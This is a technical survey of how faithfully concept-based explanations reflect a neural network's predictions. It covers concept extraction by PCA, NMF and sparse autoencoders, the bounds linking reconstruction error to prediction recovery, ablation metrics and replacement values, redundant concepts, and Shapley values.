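# Faithfulness and causal objectives in concept-based explanations of neural networks

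## Concept explanations and what makes one faithful

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction using a few properties of the input that people can name, such as the stripes in a photograph of a zebra or a mention of bad acting in a film review. Many other methods score every pixel or word for its influence on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that if the ears score higher in one picture of a cat than in another, the two sets of scores don't show how much ears matter for the class "cat". A concept applies to many inputs, so an explanation in concepts can describe how the network treats a whole class.

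A concept can be present in a network, and even correlate with a certain prediction, without affecting it. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a review that calls a film "a hot mess" and complains about the acting and directing. A language model rates the review negative with a probability of 90%. A search for recurring patterns in the model's activations may find a "directing" concept, and also a "weather" concept, because "hot" often appears next to "mess" in negative reviews. Removing "directing" lowers the probability to 60%, while removing "weather" leaves it at 90%. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general, and anyone who checked only which concepts correlate with negative predictions would accept both.

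### Splitting the network

To take a concept out of a trained classifier, researchers usually split the classifier in two at some layer. The encoder $h$ turns an input $x$ into a hidden state $z = h(x)$, the vector of activations at that layer. The head $g$ turns the hidden state into a prediction, so the whole network is $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Both parts stay fixed during the explanation. The split is often just before the final layer, because later layers tend to represent more abstract features. For example, when Zhao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify news articles, early layers gave concepts made up only of nouns or only of adjectives, while late layers gave concepts close to the news topics.

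In concept-based explanations, a concept is a human-readable property that the network represents by a direction or a group of activations in its hidden state. The concept score measures how strongly the property is present in one input. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) computes this score as the inner product of the hidden state and the concept's direction. It sets scores below a threshold to zero, since a low score means only that the input is not close to the concept. In an image network, the hidden state can hold one vector per image patch, and each concept then has a score for each patch.

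A decoder $D$ goes the other way and rebuilds a hidden state from the scores. With $s(z)$ for the list of concept scores, the detour through the concepts is

$$x \;\to\; z = h(x) \;\to\; s(z) \;\to\; \hat z = D(s(z)) \;\to\; g(\hat z),$$

and most tests of a concept explanation compare some stage of this detour with the direct route from $z$ to $g(z)$.

A person can define the concepts. In Kim and colleagues' TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a user supplies example pictures of a concept such as stripes, and a linear classifier learns to tell the network's hidden states for those pictures from its hidden states for random ones. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. For the class "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class. *α-TCAV* (2026)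 interprets a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept, near 0 as mostly negative, and around 0.5 as neutral.

Other methods, such as matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders, find concepts without labels. They fit a set of directions that is enough to rebuild the hidden states, and a person then names each direction by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. The "weather" concept is typical of what these methods find. They save the work of collecting examples and lower the risk, raised by Yeh and colleagues, that people test only the concepts they already suspect. However, they don't guarantee that a direction is meaningful to a person or affects the head's output.

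### Five properties

People want at least five different things from a set of concepts, and a set can have one of them and lack the next.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error | Rebuild the hidden state from the concept scores and measure its distance from the original. |
| Completeness | Fit the best possible map from the concept scores to the output and see how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces. |
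| Recovery of predictions | Run the head on the rebuilt hidden state, with the decoder as it is, and count how often the predicted class stays the same. |
| Causal effect of a single concept | Set one concept's score to zero, rebuild, run the head again and record the change in the output. |
| Readability | Show people the inputs with the highest scores and ask them to name what these have in common. |

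The top three rows are mathematically related. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure all three as root mean squared errors (so recovery becomes a distance between outputs, not a share of unchanged classes) and prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{recovery error} \;\le\; L \cdot \text{reconstruction error},$$

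where $L$ limits how strongly the head can magnify a change in the hidden state. Perfect reconstruction therefore gives perfect recovery, and perfect recovery gives completeness. The implications do not run backwards. And if $L$ is large, a small reconstruction error still leaves room for quite different predictions.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts, as an example from Yeh and colleagues shows. In it, $m$ independent features are each on or off with equal probability, and a network outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of them are on (the XOR function). The scores of all $m$ concepts determine the output, but any $m-1$ of them predict it no better than chance, so removing one concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0.

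Yeh and colleagues compute completeness from accuracy on the true labels, so a perfect score does not guarantee that the concepts recover the network's predictions. They subtract the accuracy of random guessing from both the accuracy attainable from the concept scores and the accuracy of the network, then divide the first result by the second. Suppose the network and the best prediction from the concepts are each right on 90% of inputs. Completeness is then 1, but the two may err on different inputs and disagree on as many as 20% of all inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object to human-provided labels in such tests for the related reason that a wrong prediction needs an explanation just as much as a right one. The definition of Kůr and colleagues avoids the problem because it measures how well the scores recover the network's own outputs.

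The causal test depends on recovery. Ablation removes one concept's score and runs the head on a rebuilt hidden state, so it measures the concept's effect in the rebuilt network. If that network's predictions already differ from the original's before ablation, a large effect is weak evidence about the original.

An explanation's readability is largely separate from its faithfulness. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies models that project a trained network's hidden states onto named concepts and predict from the result. Random projections, which have no meaning, can reach competitive accuracy in these models. Conversely, an explanation can look sensible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their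 task, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal that the answer is correct, but they would learn nothing about how the network reached it.

### One word for several measures

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its decision. Few would dispute this definition of faithfulness, but it does not specify what to compute, and papers on concept-based explanations have measured faithfulness in incompatible ways.

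Zhao and colleagues, in their work on HI-Concept, report recovery accuracy and completeness under "faithfulness" and the effect of removing a concept under "causality". Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define faithfulness as the change in the output when a single concept is perturbed, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues call causality. A set of concepts that recovers every prediction, but in which no single concept makes a difference, would therefore be faithful by Zhao and colleagues' definition and unfaithful by Li, Jin and colleagues'. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use deletion and insertion scores. For deletion, they remove concepts in order of importance and record how steeply accuracy falls. For insertion, they start from a blank hidden state, put the concepts back and record how fast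 accuracy returns. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* uses "faithfulness" to mean that a concept's score tracks the property the concept is named after.

Even measures with the same target can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures for explanations that mark words or other input features. It shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, so a faithfulness score is of little use to a reader who does not know which measure produced it. One measure keeps only the marked words and checks that the prediction stays the same, while another deletes them and checks that it changes. In the film review, the complaint about the acting might be enough to keep the prediction negative by itself, but if it is deleted, the complaint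 about the directing still keeps the prediction negative. An explanation that marks only the acting would then pass the first check and fail the second. The paper's proof does not cover concepts, but this kind of redundancy is no rarer among them.

### Correlation and intervention

Zhao and colleagues use a small causal graph to explain why "weather" looks like a reason for the prediction. The input $X$ produces two groups of features in the hidden state: the used features $Z$, which affect the prediction $Y$, and the correlated features $E$, which do not. Because $E$ and $Z$ come from the same text, they are correlated, so $E$ is also correlated with $Y$. They compare this to hot weather, which brings both ice cream sales and strong sunlight. Ice cream sales rise with the number of sunburnt people, but closing the ice cream stands would not prevent sunburn.

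If $E$ and $Z$ always occur together, observation alone cannot separate them, but an intervention that changes one while holding the other fixed can show whether the output changes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, ran this test on a case simple enough to have an exact answer. Each image showed one bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Changing only a bar's colour did not change the output, because the network, given enough data, had learned to ignore colour. TCAV nevertheless gave the colour concept a score of 1.0.

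Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused TCAV's error. If the example pictures carry the same bias, a direction that separates green from red will also partly separate vertical from horizontal, and a step along it changes both properties. Another possible reason is that the TCAV score counts only the sign of the network's response, so a negligible response that is positive on every image also yields 1.0. The result shows that the error can happen, but one artificial dataset can't establish how often it does.

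Statistics has standard terms for the effect of an intervention. Let $T$ be 1 if a case receives some treatment and 0 if not, let $y$ be the outcome, and write $do(T=1)$ for the act of imposing the treatment, as opposed to merely observing it. The individual treatment effect for a case $x$ and the average treatment effect are

$$\mathrm{ITE}(x) = E[y \mid X=x, do(T=1)] - E[y \mid X=x, do(T=0)], \qquad \mathrm{ATE} = E[\mathrm{ITE}(x)].$$

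A doctor has to estimate a treatment's average effect from groups, because each patient's outcome is seen only with or without the treatment, but a network can be run twice on the same input to measure the individual effect. Zhao and colleagues take the removal of a concept as the treatment, so the individual effect is the head's output with the concept's score set to zero minus its output with the original score. In the film review, this effect is −30 percentage points for "directing" and 0 for "weather".

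Individual effects can cancel in the average. In the XOR example, switching a feature from off to on changes the output on every input, by +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half, so the average treatment effect is zero. Zhao and colleagues train and score their concepts on the absolute change, which does not cancel.

Where the intervention takes place also matters. Goyal and colleagues intervene on images, defining a concept's effect as the average output with the concept imposed on the picture minus the average output with the concept absent. The edit passes through the encoder, as a real change in the scene would. But this method requires an edited picture in which everything else stays the same, which is easy to produce for coloured bars and hard when replacing a male doctor with a female one in the same pose and clothes. Zhao and colleagues instead set a concept's score to zero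 in the hidden state, which requires only a decoder, but they have to assume that the concepts do not cause one another.

### The network's reasons and the world's

A causal explanation of a network identifies what causes its output, not what causes the thing it predicts. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, stress that the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the true label. For example, a disease alters the retina and therefore a photograph of it. Changing the photograph can change the network's diagnosis, but it has no effect on the disease.

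An explanation can be faithful even if it names a medically or logically absurd cue, provided the network uses that cue. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see what they had learned to use. For cucumbers, accuracy on these pictures was lower when the training captions had been more reliable, which suggests that some networks relied on the captions. For such a network, "caption" is a faithful explanation, while "long and green" makes the network seem more sensible than it is.

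The same group applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high at grade 1, although doctors associate that sign with a higher grade. This is consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. TCAV can pick up mere correlations here too, so the result suggests a cause of the errors but doesn't prove it. Still, an explanation altered to match medical knowledge would have hidden the likely source of the errors. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the general problem with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and an explanation for it. They argue that the worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the model made the prediction.

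Someone producing or judging a concept explanation can start by extracting the concepts and checking what the reconstruction misses. They can then remove the concepts one at a time, measure the effect, and discard those that merely repeat the predicted class or record a frequent feature. If too little is left, they can train again with an objective that favours concepts the network uses, choosing how much weight to give it relative to reconstruction. The last step is to check the result with a test that wasn't used in training.

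## Extracting concepts by reconstruction and what it misses

To extract concepts automatically, researchers usually choose a layer and collect its hidden states for thousands of inputs, either from one class at a time or from the whole dataset. They then fit the few directions that best reconstruct those hidden states. The fit doesn't depend on the head, which is the part of the network after that layer, so two networks with the same encoder and very different heads would get the same concepts.

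### Four ways to fit the concepts

Let $Z$ be a matrix with one hidden state per row. Extraction looks for a matrix $S$ of concept scores, with one row per input and one column per concept, and a matrix $U$ with one direction per row, such that their product comes close to $Z$:

$$\min_{S,\,U}\; \lVert Z - SU \rVert_F^2 .$$

The squared norm adds up the squared differences over all entries. Kůr and colleagues write most of the common methods in roughly this form. The methods differ mainly in what $S$ and $U$ can contain.

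Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average hidden state and picks the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For a given number of concepts, no other linear method reconstructs the hidden states with a smaller squared error. However, scores can be negative and directions can cancel one another, so it's often hard to interpret a score as the presence of something.

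K-means clustering sorts the hidden states into groups and rebuilds each hidden state as the average of its group. Each hidden state then has a score of 1 for its own group and 0 for all the others. ACE, an early method for images, cuts each picture into segments and clusters the segments' hidden states, so a group can consist of patches of fur, for example.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) minimizes the same squared error but forbids negative entries in $S$ and $U$. It works on layers whose activations are never negative. Because nothing can cancel, each hidden state becomes a sum of parts, which tend to be easier to name than principal components. Two well-known methods apply NMF to image classifiers. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) factorizes the hidden states at every location in images of one class, which gives each concept a map of where it appears. If the remaining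 layers only average over locations and apply a linear classifier, a concept's contribution to the class's logit (the class score before conversion to probabilities) is the concept's average score times a fixed weight. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) applies NMF to image crops and can factorize a concept again into sub-concepts. It ranks concepts by Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the concepts.

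A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has far more features than the other methods have concepts, often more than the hidden state has entries, but uses only a few of them for any one input. In the TopK version, the encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

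The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concept directions. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains such SAEs on the hidden states of sentence classifiers with $K = 10$. The loss is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the hidden state from the batch average, plus a term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. This loss also has no term for the classifier's prediction.

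### Variance is not influence

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a hidden state has two independent features, $z_1$ with variance 9 and $z_2$ with variance 1, both with an average of zero. The head computes the logit $g(z) = 4z_2$ and ignores $z_1$. There is room for only one concept. If its direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the $z_1$ axis, the mean squared reconstruction error is

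$$1 + 8\sin^2\theta .$$

The error is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where the concept is $z_1$ itself. Dropping $z_2$ gives an error of 1, while dropping $z_1$ would give an error of 9. PCA therefore keeps $z_1$, and the head outputs zero for every input. The concept accounts for 90% of the variance in the hidden states but none of the variation in the logit. Changing the method may not help. If the features are normally distributed, k-means with two clusters also divides the data along $z_1$.

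A second concept would solve the problem here, but a real hidden state has many more directions than an explanation has concepts. Kůr and colleagues, for instance, fit between 5 and 50 concepts to hidden states with 2,048 entries. The explanation must leave some directions out, and minimising squared error tends to drop those that vary least, whether or not the head uses them.

Bhusal and colleagues measured how much ICE and CRAFT lose. They used only images that ResNet-34, an image classifier, had classified correctly, so any error after reconstruction came from the reconstruction. On these images, accuracy and recovery accuracy are the same. The network classified only 40% of the "Train" images correctly when it used hidden states rebuilt by CRAFT.

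Other classes fared better. For "English Springer", a breed of dog, both methods preserved the right answer, but the probabilities still moved a long way. Bhusal and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c} .$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ from the original hidden state and $q_c$ is the probability from the rebuilt one. If there are two classes and the probability of the correct one falls from 95% to 55%, the top class stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.41. Ablation would then start from 55% instead of the original network's 95%.

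Their averages on ResNet-34, with 25 concepts per class, also show that reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing between methods. COCO contains everyday photographs, and CelebA, used here with four classes, contains celebrity portraits.

| Dataset | Reconstruction error, ICE | Reconstruction error, CRAFT | KL divergence, ICE | KL divergence, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
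| COCO | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| CelebA | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.110 |

ICE reconstructed the hidden states better than CRAFT on all three datasets, but distorted the predictions more on two of them. On a second network, MobileNetV2, ICE again had the smaller reconstruction error on every dataset, but its KL divergence was higher than CRAFT's only on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues ran these comparisons to motivate their own method, FACE, which adds a penalty for changed predictions. They left out images that the network got wrong, so the test doesn't cover the predictions for which people may most want an explanation.

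### How far a small error protects the prediction

These failures seem to clash with the bound of Kůr and colleagues, which limits both recovery error (they call it fidelity error) and completeness error to $L$ times reconstruction error. The proof is short. $L$ is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can stretch the distance between two hidden states, so for every input

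$$\lVert g(z) - g(\hat z) \rVert \;\le\; L\, \lVert z - \hat z \rVert .$$

Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives the bound on recovery error. Completeness error is the error of the best possible map from concept scores to outputs. Decoding the scores and running the head is one such map, so completeness error can't be larger than recovery error.

Only perfect reconstruction guarantees a small recovery error for every value of $L$. In the two-feature example, $L$ is 4. Keeping $z_1$ leaves a root mean squared reconstruction error of 1 and a recovery error of 4, which equals the bound. The completeness error is also 4, because $z_1$ is independent of $z_2$ and no function of $z_1$ can predict the logit better than a constant. Keeping $z_2$ instead gives a reconstruction error of 3, so the bound allows a recovery error of up to 12, but the actual error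 is 0. Choosing the concept with the smaller bound would therefore mean keeping $z_1$, which is useless for predicting the logit.

The extraction also doesn't depend on the head's weight. If the logit were $40z_2$ instead of $4z_2$, the hidden states, the chosen concept and the reconstruction error would stay the same, but the error in the logit would be ten times as large. Bhusal and colleagues make the same argument for probabilities, showing that a linear head followed by a large fixed scaling factor can turn a tiny reconstruction error into a large change in the predicted distribution.

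In real networks, the error is usually smaller than this worst case. Kůr and colleagues fitted five kinds of concept model, including PCA, k-means, NMF and an SAE, to ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-34. The recovery error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that only weakly affect the head's output, and at the earlier stage, errors at different places in the image partly cancelled when the head averaged over them.

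A quarter of a generous bound can still be a large error. For the linear methods, the logit of the predicted class was off by about 6, which changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 400 if the other logits stay fixed. These fits were difficult because at most 50 concepts had to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An explanation of a single class should have smaller errors.

Kůr and colleagues also tried to repair the predictions afterwards by training new maps from the concept scores to the network's outputs, but these reduced the error by at most 9%. Most of the missing information was therefore absent from the scores, or at least the maps they tried could not recover it. A better decoder would not have recovered it either, so the concepts themselves would have to change.

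### Features that fire on much of the data

SAEs add a difficulty of their own, because the TopK rule limits how many features are active (have a score above zero) on one input, but not how many inputs each feature is active on. The same ten features could be active on every sentence without breaking the rule.

Le Bail and colleagues trained SAEs on datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 sentences, with one hidden state per sentence, and took 20 concepts from each. Averaged over four datasets, a concept fired on 18% to 45% of the sentences, depending on the language model. The most active features were also correlated with one another, so they added little variety to the explanation.

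Le Bail and colleagues attribute the high firing rates to the small dataset. The SAE trains on the same sentences many times, and some features come to fire on a large share of them. Plausibly, this happens because a feature that removes a little error from thousands of sentences reduces the total error on every pass, while a property found in one sentence in a thousand has only ten examples in a dataset of 10,000. Le Bail and colleagues lower the firing rates by penalizing overactive features, but this doesn't confirm their explanation, because such a penalty would lower the rates whatever their cause.

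Small samples also look risky because almost all of an SAE's features can then depend on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their seed and counts a feature as shared if the other SAE has one pointing in nearly the same direction. After training on 100 to 200 million hidden states, 20% to 31% of features were shared. After many passes over a sample of 12,288, which is close to the size of the smaller classification datasets, fewer than 0.4% were.

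This can happen even when reconstruction is good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million hidden states, using each state only once. At 5 million, reconstruction was nearly as good as in the largest run. But for one SAE design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features at 5 million matched those of the largest run, compared with 29% at 50 million. Both results concern which features appear, not how often they fire, so they are only indirect evidence about Le Bail and colleagues' explanation.

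A narrow subject alone probably doesn't cause the problem. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these reconstructed better and had more interpretable features than SAEs trained on broad text. Each of their examples presumably supplied one hidden state per token, whereas a sentence classifier supplies only one per sentence.

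*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that frequent features can also arise without any repetition when a property varies along a single direction. The proof applies to SAEs that penalize the total size of the scores instead of using the TopK rule. Scores can't be negative, so the decoder needs a baseline value and features that lead away from it. When the penalty is small, the total is lowest with the baseline at the median. If the property is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum and one feature is enough. Otherwise some inputs lie on each side of the median, and the best solution has two features that point in opposite directions, each active on at most half of the inputs. In a sentiment dataset with as many positive as negative reviews, the direction that separates the two classes would probably be split this way. A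 well-trained SAE should then produce two features that each fire on nearly half of the reviews.

### Whether dense features mean anything

Researchers call features that fire on a large share of inputs dense. It was long unclear whether they were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, with the threshold set at 10% of tokens. They removed the directions covered by one SAE's dense features from the hidden states, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features, but when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared much as before. Longer training didn't get rid of them. In this model, then, dense features come from the hidden states. Since the SAEs learned from a billion tokens, the result doesn't rule out that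 small datasets produce additional, less meaningful dense features.

Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, as Dorrell's theory predicts. Dorrell adds that such pairs disappear in SAEs whose scores can be positive or negative. It therefore makes sense to look for a dense feature's opposite before naming it, and to treat the two as ends of one scale.

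Sun and colleagues found roles for many dense features. Some track a word's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction and would explain why these features are active all the time. Others raise or lower the probability of all next words that start with a certain letter. A third group barely affects which next word is most likely but changes how spread out the probabilities are. Removing some of these features changed the spread much more than removing randomly chosen ones. However, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

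Such mixtures do occur. In a toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), inputs contain two active features on average, but the SAE can use only 1.8. If one feature tends to occur with the others, the SAE mixes part of it into their directions, which does not happen without the correlation. An SAE with too low a $K$ could therefore fuse "directing" with "weather" in film reviews because the fused direction rebuilds the hidden states more accurately within that limit.

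Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and ranked features by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that comes from one feature. The most dominant features were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates of one another. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' more favourable findings on heavily used features, because a direction can carry information that the model uses and still be hard to put into words.

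In the median SAE, which had thousands of features, the ten most frequent features made up 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they made up over 30%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore warn that checking an SAE's concept labels by averaging over randomly sampled features can mislead. Because such a sample consists almost entirely of rare features, an SAE can score well even if the few features that fire most often are uninterpretable.

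## Measuring a concept's effect by removing it

A small reconstruction error doesn't show which concepts the head uses. Researchers test this by ablation, in four steps:

1. Compute the concept scores $s$ for an input and rebuild the hidden state, $\hat z = D(s)$.
2. Replace the score of concept $j$ with a fixed value, usually zero, and rebuild again to get $\hat z_{-j}$.
3. Run the head on both hidden states to get the class probabilities $p$ and $p^{-j}$.
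4. Compare the two sets of probabilities and average over many inputs.

With $C$ classes and $E$ for the average over inputs, the usual comparisons are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean probability change} &= E\Big[\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_c |p_c - p_c^{-j}|\Big] \\
\text{total variation distance} &= E\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p_c^{-j}|\Big] \\
\text{label-flip rate} &= \Pr\big[\arg\max_c p_c \neq \arg\max_c p_c^{-j}\big] \\
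\text{change in recovery accuracy} &= \big|\mathrm{RAcc}(\hat z) - \mathrm{RAcc}(\hat z_{-j})\big|
\end{aligned}$$

In the film review, removing "directing" lowers the probability of a negative rating from 90% to 60%. With two classes, the mean probability change and the total variation distance are both 0.30, but the label doesn't flip. A drop from 51% to 49% would flip it, though the change is only 0.02. Recovery accuracy can stay the same even when 10% of labels flip, if ablation moves 5% of inputs away from the original network's class and another 5% back to it.

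The mean probability change also shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes it can't exceed 0.002, even if all the probability moves from one class to another, so total variation distance is easier to compare across datasets. Le Bail and colleagues, who use ordinary accuracy in place of recovery accuracy, found that the methods they tested ranked in the same order by flip rate, total variation distance and accuracy change.

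Other choices can matter more, but researchers often leave them implicit, as several recent papers point out. One of these papers, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution.

### The baseline and the inputs

Le Bail and colleagues use the rebuilt hidden state as the baseline because reconstruction alone can change the prediction. If reconstruction lowers the probability of the correct class from 95% to 55%, a concept that the head ignores will seem to have an effect of 40 percentage points when measured from the original hidden state, but zero when measured from the rebuilt one. Since results measured this way describe the rebuilt network, they should be reported with its recovery accuracy.

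If the decoder is linear, a third option is to subtract only the concept's contribution (its score times its direction) from the original hidden state. This keeps everything the concepts failed to capture, and the effect is measured relative to the original prediction.

The average can cover all inputs or only those in which the concept is active. Take a concept that is active in 200 of 10,000 reviews, or 2%, and suppose that ablating it flips 100 of them. The global flip rate is 1% and the conditional flip rate is 50%. Setting a score to zero changes nothing where it was already zero, so

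$$\text{global effect} = \text{activation rate} \times \text{conditional effect}.$$

In causal inference, the global effect is called the average treatment effect, and the conditional effect is called the average treatment effect on the treated. The global effect measures how much of the classifier's overall behaviour depends on the concept, and the conditional effect measures how much the concept matters when it is present. A rare but decisive concept therefore ranks low by global effect but can rank at the top by conditional effect, even if it matters for only a handful of inputs.

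Le Bail and colleagues' results for BERT show how much the choice between conditional and global flip rates can change a comparison. Concepts from independent component analysis, a linear method, were active on every sentence and had an average conditional flip rate of 2.5%. Concepts from a standard SAE had almost the same conditional rate, 2.0%, but were active on only 20% of sentences. If every SAE concept matched these averages, the SAE's global rate would be about 0.4%, a sixth of the rate for independent component analysis.

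Conditional effects are also noisier. In a test set of 1,000 reviews, the 2% concept is active in only 20, so if the true flip rate is 50%, the measured rate could plausibly fall between 30% and 70%. It is best to report both effects along with the activation rate.

### Zero, the mean or another value

A score of zero means "absent" only for some concepts. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the default value, as it is for SAE features. Zero is also the default for NMF scores. PCA scores average zero, so zero ablation is the same as mean ablation, and neither makes the concept absent.

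Replacing a concept's score with its mean also has problems. If a concept scores 10 in 2% of inputs and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.2, so mean ablation adds a trace of the concept to the other 98%. If half the inputs score +1 and the other half −1, the mean is 0, which is not the score of any input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of a replacement value. It deletes information about the input, which is what the test is supposed to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network treats the input as a different one or as unlike anything in its training data. They propose using the constant that disturbs the predictions least. No constant carries information about the input, so any additional damage from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

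They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and the model has to name the person Mary gives something to. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as resample ablation, which inserts the component's value from a random other input. Most of the importance measured by the other three methods was therefore spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and layers, which have no natural zero, so the problem is probably smaller for sparse concepts.

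A fixed replacement value can strengthen the signal it is meant to remove. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places replacement values on a scale defined by pairs of true and false statements. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes the signal. Setting it to 0 makes the neuron signal "false" for both statements, four times as strongly as it originally did for the false one.

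### When removing either concept changes nothing

Suppose a classifier rates a review negative if the acting or the directing is bad, and a review complains about both.

| Concepts left in the hidden state | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Acting and directing | Negative |
| Directing only | Negative |
| Acting only | Negative |
| Neither | Positive |

If two concepts are the entire reason for a prediction and either is enough to produce it, removing only one has no effect. Mueller argues that interpretability methods that change one thing at a time systematically miss such causes.

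Set ablation, which removes several concepts at once, solves the problem if someone tries the right set. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs but over a million possible sets, so it makes sense to start with concepts whose directions nearly coincide or that tend to be active together. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a reason to start there. In the paper's small language model, training had spread each feature over many units, and ablating one unit barely changed the predictions. The paper recommends removing the shared direction from all units at once.

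Another approach starts with every concept at zero and inserts one. In the example, inserting either complaint makes the prediction negative. Insertion tests whether a concept is sufficient by itself, and removal tests whether it is necessary given the others. If the classifier instead required both complaints, removing either would flip the prediction, but inserting either alone would not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two tests can disagree completely in a simplified network, where transferring any one component from another input flips the decision but ablating any one component does not.

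Later layers of large networks can also compensate for an ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in the Mary and John sentences. Removing all of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) held these backup heads at their normal outputs, which prevented part of the compensation and confirmed that they contribute to it.

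Ahmad and colleagues think much of this compensation is already there before the ablation. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later directions they examined, 52 pushed against these neurons' signal, and pushed less as the signal faded. Ablating the neurons therefore also removes the opposition, so the output changes less than the neurons' own contribution would suggest. The change in output is a valid measure of how much the output depends on a concept, but not of the concept's direct contribution.

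### Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the effect of a whole set among its members. Insert the concepts one after another, record the change as concept $j$ enters, and average over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the value of a set $S$ and there are $m$ concepts in total, this average is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

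In ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues use completeness as $v$. They choose Shapley values because only these satisfy four conditions: the values add up to the completeness of the whole set, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two completeness measures are the same weighted sum of the values for each measure.

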